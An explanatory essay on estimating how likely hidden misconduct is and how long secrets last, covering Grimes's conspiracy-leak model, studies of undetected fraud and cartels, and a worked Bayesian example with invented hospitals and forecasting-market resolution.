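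But Ross's 7,327 years isn't a realistic estimate either. Grimes got his low value of p by dividing one leak among all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), most of whom knew nothing about PRISM. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the number who knew may have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, each had about a 410 in a million chance of leaking per year, a hundred times Grimes's figure. An estimate that counts only the people who know the secret should therefore use the higher rate as well.

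If 300 people had known about a faked Moon landing, and each had been as likely to leak as the 300 people assumed to have known of PRISM at the NSA, the chance of exposure would have reached 95 per cent by about 1995. If each had leaked at Grimes's original rate, the chance of exposure by 2026 would be under 7 per cent. Only the first calculation is consistent, though it depends on a guess about how many people knew of PRISM. Hagen mentions a better argument that needs no such guess. Soviet astronomers tracked the flight, and their government would have been eager to expose a fake.

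Grimes's results for the vaccine accusation depend heavily on who is counted as a conspirator. If only the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were hiding the dangers of vaccines, he counts 22,000 conspirators and estimates a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 34.8 years. Adding the staff of the big drug companies shortens this to 3.15 years. The accusation was less than twenty years old in 2016, so the longer figure is a weak argument against it.

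Hagen reports a radio debate between Grimes and Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted *Lancet* paper had hinted at a link between a vaccine and autism. Grimes said the plot Wakefield alleged would need 25,000 to 50,000 active collaborators, and Wakefield replied that five people could have faked the data. Refuting that claim takes evidence other than an estimate of how many people the plot would need.

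Grimes argues that it is fair to count every member of a scientific organisation as a conspirator because researchers check one another's results. If five of them faked a study, others would notice unless they were in the plot too. Hagen doubts that researchers would look hard at a result they expected and welcomed. He is right about a single study, but a vaccine that caused autism would do so everywhere, and researchers in many countries could find the effect without seeing anyone's files.

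Martin's accusation includes both kinds of claim. If the blood thinner kills many patients, doctors abroad will see the deaths too. But they can't check whether the agency buried the reports, because that depends on what a few officials did in one building.

### The secrets nobody knows about

All the data in Grimes's first table come from secrets that were exposed. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to concluding that all toupees look bad because nobody notices the good ones.

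Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 institutions are hiding misconduct. Twenty are careless, and 18 of those get caught within ten years. The other 80 are careful, and only 8 of them get caught. The public knows of 26 cases, 18 of them at careless institutions. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that most wrongdoers are careless, when 80 of the 100 are careful.

Grimes acknowledges the problem but thinks his other assumptions are cautious enough to make up for it. He adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but people know about Watergate because it came out, so it has the same bias as the other cases. Ross argues that the PRISM rate would be a safe lower limit only if no big secret had ever had more discreet keepers, and nobody knows whether that is true. He sees no practical way to measure p, since psychologists can't recruit ruthless people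 and threaten them with ruin for talking.

Records that governments release on a schedule might give a fairer sample, because their release doesn't depend on a leak. In 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to stage terrorist acts and blame Cuba. Kennedy's administration didn't carry it out, and the documents became public in 1997, when a board reviewing records on his assassination released them. That secret lasted 35 years among people at the top of the armed forces. (Estimating how much misconduct never surfaces at all takes other methods.)

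Ross also objects that the formula treats every year and every person as independent. Someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is less likely to leak it in the next year than a newcomer, and conspirators can threaten one another into silence. The risk of a leak therefore probably falls as a secret ages, so a secret that survives its first few years may last much longer than the formula implies.

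Hagen thinks the Tuskegee study alone refutes Grimes. The study began in 1932 and became public in 1972, but Grimes counts only the 25 years from 1947, by which time doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen correctly objects that the doctors had deceived the men from the start and that the study was unethical throughout. Counting all 40 years lowers the estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, and lowers the chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people comes out within 25 years from 9.5 to about 6 per cent.

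Hagen also argues that if 6,700 people could keep a secret for forty years, nobody can safely dismiss an accusation of similar size and age. But Grimes's formula gives a group of 6,700 about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret that long, so the case is unsurprising by his figures. One success shows only that such a secret can last. Hagen's argument is a valid objection to the word "untenable" and to treating 1,000 people as a limit.

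### Secret for long enough

Sunstein and Vermeule wrote that in open societies government action "does not usually remain secret for very long". In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* (2018), the philosopher David Coady asks what "very long" means, since a plot needs to stay hidden only until the plotters have what they want. Sunstein and Vermeule's own examples are the Bush administration's wiretapping without court orders and the CIA's secret prisons, where it tortured detainees. Both ran for years before the press reported them. Coady adds that the only person punished over the torture programme was a CIA whistleblower.

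If health officials hid death reports until they had retired on full pensions, their plan would have worked even if the reports came out a year later. But Hagen grants that exposure is the kind of failure that matters when judging a decades-old accusation. Tom wants to know whether the truth would have come out by now, and knowing whether the officials got their pensions doesn't help him answer that.

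Coady's argument does affect how suspicious Tom should be at the outset. As Coady reads them, Sunstein and Vermeule think officials rarely conspire, because they expect to be exposed and punished. If officials usually get what they want before they are exposed and then escape punishment, they have less reason to hold back, so an accusation deserves a higher prior probability than it would in a country that caught and punished officials promptly.

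### Leaks that nobody believes

Grimes assumes that one leak ends a conspiracy, and Hagen replies with cases in which it didn't. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also tried to warn people. The government prosecuted Drake, and few people paid much attention to these warnings until 2013, when Edward Snowden produced documents that proved what the NSA was doing.

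Frederic Whitehurst, the chemist who exposed misconduct at the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, lost his job and waited years to be vindicated. Peter Buxtun, a US Public Health Service employee, complained repeatedly about the Tuskegee study before a journalist published the story. A group of Black professionals, including one of Buxtun's colleagues, sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened.

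In other cases it is hard to say whether anyone has leaked anything. Several people have claimed or hinted that they played a part in killing Kennedy, including E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer convicted over Watergate. Hagen does not offer these confessions as proof, and some of them are plainly false. But "someone would have talked" is a poor argument about Kennedy's death, because people did talk, and the disagreement is about whether to believe them.

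Hagen has refuted the assumption, but this hardly affects Grimes's numbers. Grimes counted the six years from the start of PRISM to the release of Snowden's documents, ignoring earlier warnings. His p is therefore already the chance of a leak that people believe, which is smaller than the chance of any leak. The lesson for Martin is to check whether anyone at the agency has already complained, perhaps in an unpublished letter to a newspaper or a claim for unfair dismissal. A complaint made before his accusation would be independent evidence.

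### Six secrets that came out

Some secrets lasted much longer than others. Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German codes in the Second World War, hid no misconduct but is the best-known example of a large group keeping a secret. The FBI's COINTELPRO programme worked to infiltrate and discredit political groups, especially on the left, and included an attempt to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Under MKUltra, the CIA gave LSD and other drugs to people without their consent. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and rigged the machines so that they could read the messages.

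| Secret | People involved | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park's codebreaking | About 10,000 at its peak | 35 (1939 to 1974) | A retired officer published a book with official permission |
| Tuskegee study | Unknown; Grimes assumes 6,700 | 40 (1932 to 1972) | Buxtun gave documents to a reporter |
| COINTELPRO | Unknown | 15 (1956 to 1971) | Activists burgled an FBI office and posted its files to newspapers |
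| MKUltra | Unknown, but at least 185 researchers outside the CIA | About 22 (1953 to 1975) | Press reports led to official inquiries |
| Crypto AG | Unknown; few of the firm's own staff | 50 (1970 to 2020) | Journalists obtained an internal CIA history |
| NSA mass surveillance (PRISM) | Unknown; Grimes assumes 30,000 | 6 (2007 to 2013) | Snowden gave documents to journalists |

Bletchley Park is the only case with a good count of the people who knew, and most of them knew only their own small part. The dates when the secrets came out are also less exact than they look. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to Moscow during the war, so in one sense the secret was out thirty years before the British public heard it. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto AG's machines, but the company denied it and went on selling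 them for more than twenty years.

### What helps a secret last

Crypto AG and Tuskegee, the two longest-lived secrets in the table that involved real deception, both depended on people who did not think they were hiding anything. Most of Crypto AG's employees believed they were selling good machines. The Tuskegee doctors published their findings in medical journals, and many seem to have thought the study was proper. Because insiders who see nothing wrong have nothing to confess, Hagen thinks the structure of a conspiracy matters as well as its size.

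Unwitting helpers also put a secret at risk. At Crypto AG, the people who knew the secret had to keep correcting the work of those who didn't. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

Dividing secret work into compartments limits what each person can reveal by talking, but it doesn't protect the files. Snowden's job as a contractor gave him access to documents from programmes he did not work on. The activists who exposed COINTELPRO broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania, which held enough documents to reveal operations across the country. Documents mattered in nearly all of these cases because officials could not dismiss them as they had dismissed Drake and Binney. Richard Helms understood this when, as director of the CIA, he ordered the MKUltra files destroyed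 in 1973. The inquiries established that MKUltra had existed, but as Coady notes, nobody knows how many people the CIA experimented on or how many died.

Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept quiet partly because they had all signed the Official Secrets Act and faced legal penalties for talking. They were also proud of the work and thought secrecy protected their country. The eight people who burgled the FBI office had similar reasons for silence, and kept their names secret until several came forward in 2014. Snowden faced penalties at least as severe as theirs but leaked anyway because he thought the programmes were wrong. Fear of prison may work well alongside loyalty, but it seems less effective on people who are ashamed of the secret.

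Misconduct is much easier to hide when its victims can't complain or don't know that anyone has harmed them. The men in the Tuskegee study were poor Black sharecroppers, and their doctors hid from them that they had syphilis. The CIA tested drugs on prisoners, mental patients and others who, in one officer's words, "could not fight back". COINTELPRO's targets, by contrast, were organised and suspicious, and the burglars who exposed it came from the antiwar movement that the FBI was watching. COINTELPRO lasted 15 years, and the Tuskegee study lasted 40.

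These are six famous cases, and all of them came out, so they can only suggest what to look for. What they suggest about Martin's accusation depends on what he thinks happened. If the agency received hundreds of death reports and destroyed them, the secret should be hard to keep, because hospital doctors all over the country have copies, no secrecy law stops them from talking, and some of the families have lawyers. But perhaps two officials recorded the deaths under the wrong cause, and everybody else filed them in good faith. The families would then have no reason to complain and the auditor would find every report in its place, so the secret could easily last until somebody checked the causes of death against the hospitals' own records.

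## How much misconduct is never found?

If nobody ever checks those causes of death, Martin's agency will never appear in a list of exposed secrets. Grimes took all his leak rates from secrets that got out. Researchers can still estimate how much misconduct stays hidden, even though they can't name the cases. They have used several methods, including the one biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it, to estimate the detection rate, which is the share of actual misconduct that somebody finds. Some estimate the share that is eventually found and others the share found each year, and people who quote the figures often confuse the two.

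### When an auditor collapses

We can learn what ordinary searches miss by looking at cases where people suddenly started to search much harder. In late 2001 the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of the large companies on the US stock market. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for what Andersen had missed, as did journalists and investors who profit when a share price falls.

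In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have cleaned up their books in advance.

Take the companies that had to correct their accounts for something worse than a clerical error. The published figures imply that there were 51 of these among the former Andersen clients, or 14.4 per cent, and 117 among the others, or 4.9 per cent. Suppose that the two groups had misreported equally often, and that the new searchers found everything there was to find at Andersen's clients. Then:

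normal detection rate = 4.9 / 14.4 = 0.34

The researchers did the same sum for three other kinds of case.

| What they counted | Cases in both groups | Normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that an auditor brought to light | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholders' lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement actions by the US stock-market regulator | 59 | 52% |

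They trust the first two rows most, because new auditors were best placed to find those cases. Their best estimate is that one fraud in three normally comes out (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 24 to 45 per cent). In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large American companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by one third gives about 10 per cent. By this estimate, most of the companies misleading their investors in any given year were never caught.

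The new searchers surely did not find every fraud. If they found 80 per cent of the frauds at Andersen's old clients, the normal detection rate is about 27 per cent, not 33. Assuming they found them all makes hidden fraud look rarer than it was, so the researchers call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

The other assumption, that Andersen's clients cheated as often as other companies, could be wrong in the opposite direction. If they had cheated one and a half times as often, the normal detection rate would be about half. The Enron scandal gives reason to suspect something like this, and Dyck and colleagues looked for it. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, including scores that flag suspicious accounts, Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than the rest. The two groups also showed no significant difference in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded.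 If the new auditors had only sped up discoveries that were coming anyway, the other companies should have been catching up by then.

A harder problem is that some of the extra cases may not have been misconduct. Almost all the lawsuits were settled without a court deciding whether anyone had intended to deceive. Suspicion may also lead to accusations against honest companies, and a nervous new auditor may insist on corrections that another auditor would not have required. If some of the extra cases arose in these ways, ordinary scrutiny misses less misconduct than it seems to.

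The figure of 10 per cent also depends on applying to lawsuits a detection rate measured mostly on faulty accounts. Using the rate for the lawsuits themselves, 47 per cent, would lower the figure to 7 per cent. The researchers think 47 per cent is too high, because a new auditor would not discover, say, that the auction house Sotheby's was fixing prices with its rival. Their view is reasonable, but it is a judgement. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies engaged in it. A detection rate between a quarter and a half fits their evidence better than exactly one third does.

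The answer also depends heavily on what counts as misconduct. By the same method, an estimated 41 per cent of large companies were misreporting their accounts in ways worse than a clerical error, though many of these misstatements may have been trivial.

### How long until somebody is caught?

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. If the cartels that authorities catch have usually run for many years, the chance of being caught in any one year is probably low. If that chance is the same every year, it equals one divided by the average duration, so an average of six years implies about 17 per cent a year.

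*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) applied this reasoning to American cases and put the yearly chance of detection at 13 to 17 per cent at most. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimated about 13 per cent from cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. More recent estimates vary more. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) estimated 10.7 per cent, and *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) estimated 18 to 31 per cent for Peru.

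These figures are not the share of cartels that get caught, though people often read them that way. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…?*, explain why. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members quarrel and give up. Its expected duration is the same either way, and the data include only discovered cartels.

In two hypothetical countries, 15 per cent of cartels end each year. In the first, the authorities catch all of those cartels. In the second, they catch 1 per cent of cartels each year, and the other 14 per cent fall apart undetected. The average cartel lasts about six and a half years in both countries, and so does the average *convicted* cartel, because in this simple model the authorities catch a fair sample. A researcher with only the conviction records therefore couldn't tell the two countries apart,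 even though the first eventually catches every cartel and the second catches one in fifteen.

The estimates are upper bounds on the yearly chance that a cartel is caught, and by themselves they don't show how many cartels are never caught. Harrington and Wei found a brief to a US appeals court that cited the American and European studies as evidence that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. They add that one of them had also misinterpreted the studies in published work.

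If some cartels are more fragile or easier to discover than others, the convicted ones are not a fair sample. Harrington and Wei calculated that this makes only a modest difference to the average duration, and they estimated that a cartel has a 17 per cent chance of ending, for any reason, in a given year. Official durations may also be too short, because prosecutors usually date a cartel's start from their earliest evidence or negotiate the date with the defendants.

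An upper limit on the chance of detection can still help in setting fines. To deter a cartel, a fine has to be at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of being caught. In 2013 Peru's competition authority recommended assuming a chance of 41 to 60 per cent for collusion, without much evidence for the range. Galano and García Oré's central estimate is 25 per cent. For a cartel that makes a million dollars a year in illegal profit, the minimum fine is two million if the chance is 50 per cent and four million if it is 25 per cent. The true chance is probably below the upper limit, so even four million may be too little.

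Figures on occupational fraud, in which people cheat their own employer, have the same limitation. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes a large collection of cases every two years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 from 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was found, and 43 per cent came to light after a tip, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). More than half of the tips came from employees. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026), a third of the frauds had lasted less than six months and only 5 per cent more than five years, but those few had cost their victims far more, with a median loss of $1.12 million.

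The twelve-month figure, which also appears in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only cases that fraud examiners investigated. It leaves out a bookkeeper who stole for twenty years and retired without being caught. In these cases the employer is the victim and wants to catch the thief. When the institution itself is the culprit, as Martin thinks the health agency is, its managers have an interest in hiding the misconduct. The figure on tips is more useful to him because it gives him a reason to ask what happens to agency employees who report a problem.

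### Overlapping lists

Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking them, putting them back and fishing again later. The proportion of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the proportion of the whole population they marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of cases.

Suppose Ines, Martin's sister, wants to know how many patients the blood thinner has killed. Hospital records give her 40 deaths. Lawyers for the families have a list of 30, and 12 of these are also on the hospitals' list. The lawyers therefore found 12 of the hospitals' 40, or 30 per cent. If they were equally good at finding the deaths that the hospitals missed, their 30 cases are 30 per cent of all the deaths:

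estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together name 58 different people, so about 42 deaths are on neither. Ines can't say who they were, but she can compare the estimate with the number of deaths the agency has on file.

The estimate is very sensitive to its weakest assumption, which is that being on one list makes a death neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If hospitals tell bereaved families which lawyer to call, the lists will share too many names, and the estimate will be too low. If families go to a lawyer because the hospital never recorded the death, the lists will share too few, and the estimate will be too high.

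| Deaths on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 |
| 6 | 200 | 136 |

Usually the lists share too many, because an obvious case is easy for everybody to find. In the extreme, some deaths may be out of reach of both lists, perhaps because a doctor blamed a stroke on old age and the family believed it. There could be 300 of these, and Ines would still have her 40, her 30 and her 12. Her estimate covers only deaths that could have appeared on either list, so the method can't detect a perfectly kept secret. (A third list, from a source of a different kind, would help her to check whether the first two depend on each other.)

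The economist Peter Ormosi adapted the idea to cartels in *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011). He had no second list, so he used the European Commission's record of catching the same companies more than once. If the Commission caught a company in 1990 and again in 1994, the company could presumably still have been caught in the years between, and the Commission missed it each time. Ormosi used many such histories to estimate how often the Commission misses a company it could have caught. His data covered 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders.

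Ormosi's estimate of the chance of being caught was below 20 per cent in most years from 1985 to 2005, and often below 10. He later extended the data to 588 companies and the year 2009, and García-Verdugo and colleagues report that the new estimates were mostly between 10 and 20 per cent. Ormosi treats his figures, like Bryant and Eckard's, as upper limits, because companies that have never been caught are probably harder to catch than those that have.

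The ceiling is uncertain, though. Other researchers have objected that a company may stop colluding for a few years and then start again. The model counts such a company as missed even in its honest years, when there may have been nothing new to find, which lowers the estimate. Also, only 29 per cent of the companies caught were still catchable a year later, and Ormosi can't tell whether the rest, which disappeared from the record, had reformed or learned to hide.

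In his summary, he writes that less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, which confuses the chance of discovery in a given year with the share that are eventually discovered. A company that stays in a cartel for six years, with a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year, has a 62 per cent chance of being caught at some point.

In a later paper, Davies and Ormosi used simulations to estimate how much harm cartels do, and concluded that undetected cartels do at least twice as much as detected ones. This doesn't confirm the Andersen result that two frauds in three stay hidden, despite the similar ratio, because it measures the harm from cartels rather than the number of frauds.

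### Asking the people who did it

Researchers can also survey people anonymously about their own misconduct. Scientists are the best-studied group. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli pooled the existing surveys and found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, while about 14 per cent said they knew of a colleague who had. The gap is large enough to suggest that some guilty scientists don't admit it, though the second figure isn't a better estimate of how many cheat, because seven colleagues may all report the same person.

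Some surveys therefore protect the people answering with a coin toss. Everyone is asked whether they have cheated, then tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads must say yes, and those who get tails must tell the truth, so nobody can tell from a yes whether that person cheated. Among 1,000 people, about 500 say yes because of the coin. If 520 say yes, the other 20 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, which suggests that 4 per cent have cheated. But the number of heads can easily be 16 above or below 500, which is nearly as many as the 20 extra yeses, so a precise estimate needs thousands of participants.

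Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a version of this method in a survey, published in 2022, that nearly 7,000 researchers in the Netherlands completed. They estimated that in the previous three years about 4 per cent had fabricated data and about 4 per cent had falsified data. Both estimates are higher than Fanelli's figure although they cover a shorter time, as one would expect if the method makes people more honest.

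The survey result has other possible explanations. Most of the people invited didn't take part, and nobody knows whether cheats are more or less likely than others to respond. Mistaken answers also distort the estimate more when cheating is rare. If 2 per cent of honest people misread the instructions and say yes, a survey will put the rate of cheating at 2 per cent in a profession that has none. Lying lowers the estimate and carelessness raises it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

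A further problem with surveys of people who are only in a position to know about misconduct is that they collect opinions. In the 1980s researchers asked American and European competition lawyers what share of cartels the authorities detect, and the lawyers put it at less than half. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs put the share of companies misrepresenting their performance at 18 per cent. The ACFE's well-known figure that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud is also an estimate by its examiners.

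### Arguing about the hidden part

On this evidence, people are right to suspect that much wrongdoing stays hidden, at least for large American companies around 2000 and probably for cartels. If only a third to a half of frauds are found, "they would have been caught by now" is a weak defence of any particular company.

Martin would welcome these results, but the researchers ran a test that could have counted against widespread hidden fraud, which he has refused to do. Dyck and colleagues could have found that no more fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients than at other companies. That would have suggested that ordinary auditors miss very little, or at least that a much harder search turns up nothing new. A critic who thinks their estimate is too high can look for signs that Andersen's clients were unusually prone to fraud, and one who thinks it is too low can look for frauds that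 the new auditors also missed.

Nobody has used these methods to measure how often drug regulators bury reports of deaths, and a figure for company accounts may be badly wrong for a public agency. Somebody could measure it by deliberately arranging a second check like the one that followed Andersen's collapse. The agency's usual auditor would check all the files for unrecorded deaths, and a second team, with access to the hospitals' copies, would check a random tenth of them as thoroughly as it could. If the second team found nine unrecorded deaths in its tenth and the usual auditor had found only three of those nine, the auditor's clean reports from earlier years would be much weaker evidence than the agency claims. If neither found any, Martin would have to explain how the agency had also got the hospitals to hide deaths.

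## How can a forecaster put a number on hidden misconduct?

Nobody has run that kind of second check on a drug regulator, and accusations usually reach the public long before anyone measures anything, so a forecaster has to work with rough rates from other fields and whatever evidence has come out so far. Suppose a newspaper reports that Merrow Hospitals, an invented group of twelve hospitals, has been hiding deaths, and Ines asks Tom how likely it is.

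### A worked estimate

Tom first turns "hiding deaths" into a claim that is either true or false. He asks whether, between January 2022 and December 2024, managers at Merrow deliberately left at least ten deaths after surgery out of the figures they send to the national regulator. Clerical mistakes wouldn't count, and neither would bad surgery that the group reported honestly. If he left the accusation vague, almost any later scandal at Merrow would seem to confirm it.

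Next he needs a prior, so he looks for a reference class, a set of comparable cases whose frequency he knows. He takes hospital groups that compile their own death figures. Suppose that over a typical three-year period regulators catch 3 per cent of them falsifying the figures. If regulators catch only one offender in three, as the study of Arthur Andersen's clients suggested for company fraud, then:

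prior = share caught / detection rate = 0.03 / (1/3) = 0.09

A forecaster can easily count the same checks twice. Out of 100 groups, nine falsify their figures and regulators catch three of them. If Merrow had already passed all the usual checks, it would be one of the 97 uncaught groups, six of them guilty, and Tom should start with an estimate of about 6 per cent. He starts at 9 per cent because the checks on these years have barely begun, and he will count the first serious check as evidence.

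Before reading further, he writes down what would lower his estimate. It would fall if an inquiry saw the wards' own records and found nothing, or if Merrow's figures matched the public register of deaths, but a denial would hardly change it.

Three things have happened since the story broke. A senior nurse has signed a complaint that names two managers and the months in which deaths went missing. Unhappy employees sometimes make false complaints, but Tom thinks 40 per cent of guilty groups would have faced one this specific by now, against 10 per cent of innocent groups, a likelihood ratio of 4. Merrow has refused to comment, but its lawyers refuse to comment on every dispute, so the refusal has a ratio of 1. The regulator has held an inquiry and found nothing. Tom thinks an inquiry that had the nurse's complaint would find nothing 40 per cent of the time if the group were guilty and every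 time if it were innocent, so the ratio is 0.4.

posterior odds = 9/91 × 4 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.158

This is a probability of 0.158/1.158, or about 14 per cent. Of 1,000 groups like Merrow, 90 are guilty and 910 are innocent. A complaint like the nurse's turns up at 36 of the guilty groups and 91 of the innocent ones. An inquiry then exposes 22 of the 36, which leaves 14 guilty groups among the 105 that had a complaint and were not exposed.

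Tom still has to assign a probability to a cover-up good enough to beat any inquiry. He thinks one guilty group in ten has left no trace, which is 9 of the 90. By definition these look exactly like innocent groups, so a complaint turns up at only about one of them, from somebody who guessed correctly. That group is among the 14 at the end.

Tom therefore tells Ines that the accusation has about a 14 per cent chance of being true. About 1 of those 14 points comes from a version that nobody could ever detect, which Tom takes seriously but does not assume. If a much better inquiry also found nothing, the other 13 points would nearly vanish, but that 1 point would stay.

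### How far the answer moves

Tom guessed most of these inputs, so he changes them one at a time.

| What Tom changes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Regulators catch half of offenders (prior 6%) | 9% |
| Regulators catch a quarter of offenders (prior 12%) | 18% |
| The complaint has a ratio of 2 | 7% |
| The complaint has a ratio of 10 | 28% |
| Merrow usually does comment, so its refusal has a ratio of 2 | 24% |
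| The inquiry had a 90% chance of finding the wrong | 4% |
| The inquiry had a 20% chance of finding the wrong | 24% |
| Perfect secrecy | 9% |

The last row is the prior again, because perfect secrecy cancels the nurse's complaint along with the inquiry.

If Tom moves several inputs in the same direction, the range is much wider. A 6 per cent prior, a weak complaint and an excellent inquiry give about 1 per cent. A 12 per cent prior, a complaint with a likelihood ratio of 10 and a poor inquiry give 52 per cent. An honest report would include this range and explain that Ines should look next at the quality of the inquiry and of the complaint, which matter more than anything else she could easily find out. She can ask which records the inspectors opened and whether the nurse had worked on the wards in question.

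### Did it happen, and will anyone prove it?

Ines might ask a second question, whether the wrongdoing will come to light in the next four years. People often treat this as the same question, but the answer is much lower. Suppose a guilty group has a 13 per cent chance of exposure each year, a figure borrowed from studies of cartels, where it is probably an upper limit. The chance that a guilty group stays hidden for four years is 0.87⁴, or 57 per cent, so:

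P(exposed within 4 years) = 0.14 × (1 − 0.87⁴) = 0.06

| Years from now | Chance that someone has exposed it | Belief in guilt if nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 13% | 1% |

The table gives every guilty group the same yearly risk of exposure, so it omits groups that leave no trace. Including them would make the last figure slightly higher.

Forecasts of exposure can even mislead readers about which of two people is more suspicious. Suppose Martin is 90 per cent sure that Merrow is guilty, but thinks its managers are so careful that the yearly chance of exposure is 1 per cent. He should then put the probability of exposure within four years at 3.5 per cent. That is lower than Tom's 6 per cent, although Martin is far more suspicious.

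### How forecasting sites settle secret questions

Most public forecasts about hidden misconduct predict whether it will be exposed. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and earn scores, while on Manifold they trade with play money. On both sites, someone eventually has to declare the answer, which is called resolving the question, and that may not be possible if the misconduct stays secret.

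One solution is to wait for strong evidence. The creator of Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* will leave the market open indefinitely unless they become at least 98 per cent confident of the answer and important new evidence is unlikely. A trader on a spin-off market, *When will we know that COVID-19 came from a laboratory?*, was about 90 per cent sure that this would never happen, reasoning that new evidence gets harder to find every day.

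If traders care only about the payout, the price of such a market is the probability of a laboratory origin *given that somebody eventually settles the matter*, which can differ greatly from the plain probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trader thinks a laboratory origin is 30 per cent likely. If a natural origin is three times as likely to be proved, when true, as a laboratory one, the right price is about 12 per cent. If the laboratory origin is three times as likely to be proved, the right price is about 56 per cent. Nobody can prove that a hospital group like Merrow never hid a death, so a market on Merrow that settles only on proof could settle only on guilt, and its price should be close to 100 per cent however unlikely guilt is.

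Forecasters can also settle a question by what an official body announces. In Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated…* (2021), 205 forecasters gave a 37 per cent chance that some federal body would conclude by June 2022 that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. The question resolved as "ambiguous" that December. By then the FBI had judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was more likely, and the title doesn't make clear whether such a judgment counts as a conclusion. A later question, Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support…* (2021), had clearer terms and resolved No, with forecasters at 1 per cent. That was a good forecast of how intelligence agencies behave, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as the probability of a laboratory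 origin.

A third approach, reciprocal scoring, judges forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts, so no one needs to know the truth. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021) asked for people's real opinions and never scored them. A companion question, *What will be the consensus crowd forecast on October 1, 2021* (2021), was scored, and in it 99 people predicted where the crowd's opinion would end up. They put 64 per cent on the range from 30 to 40 per cent, and the crowd finished at 35. This showed that these forecasters could predict one another, but not that the crowd knew anything about the virus. The organisers also admitted that a player could enter a false opinion on the first question to improve a score on the second, and asked people not to.

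Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make this kind of scheme harder to game. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market may end at random. The last person has seen every earlier forecast, so the market pays almost everyone else according to how close they came to the final one. If the last forecast is r and an earlier person reported p, that person's payment is:

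r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

For a given r this is highest when p equals r, so people do best to report what they expect a better-informed person to believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the few trials of markets that settle themselves. In one trial, these markets predicted the share of black balls as accurately as ordinary markets did, and in another they did slightly worse. It also describes yes-or-no questions on which every group did no better than chance, probably because the participants knew nothing useful about them. A crowd guessing about Merrow from the same newspaper story might also know nothing useful, and if they all made the same mistake, the scheme would still pay them.

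### Wording the question and scoring the answer

For Merrow, Tom would write at least two questions, the first about exposure: "By 31 December 2030, will a court, a coroner or the national regulator publicly find that Merrow's managers deliberately left ten or more deaths after surgery out of their figures for 2022 to 2024?" The question has a deadline and a list of who can decide it, and it resolves No if nobody publishes anything. His forecast is 6 per cent, and he should publish his 14 per cent beside it so that readers don't confuse the two.

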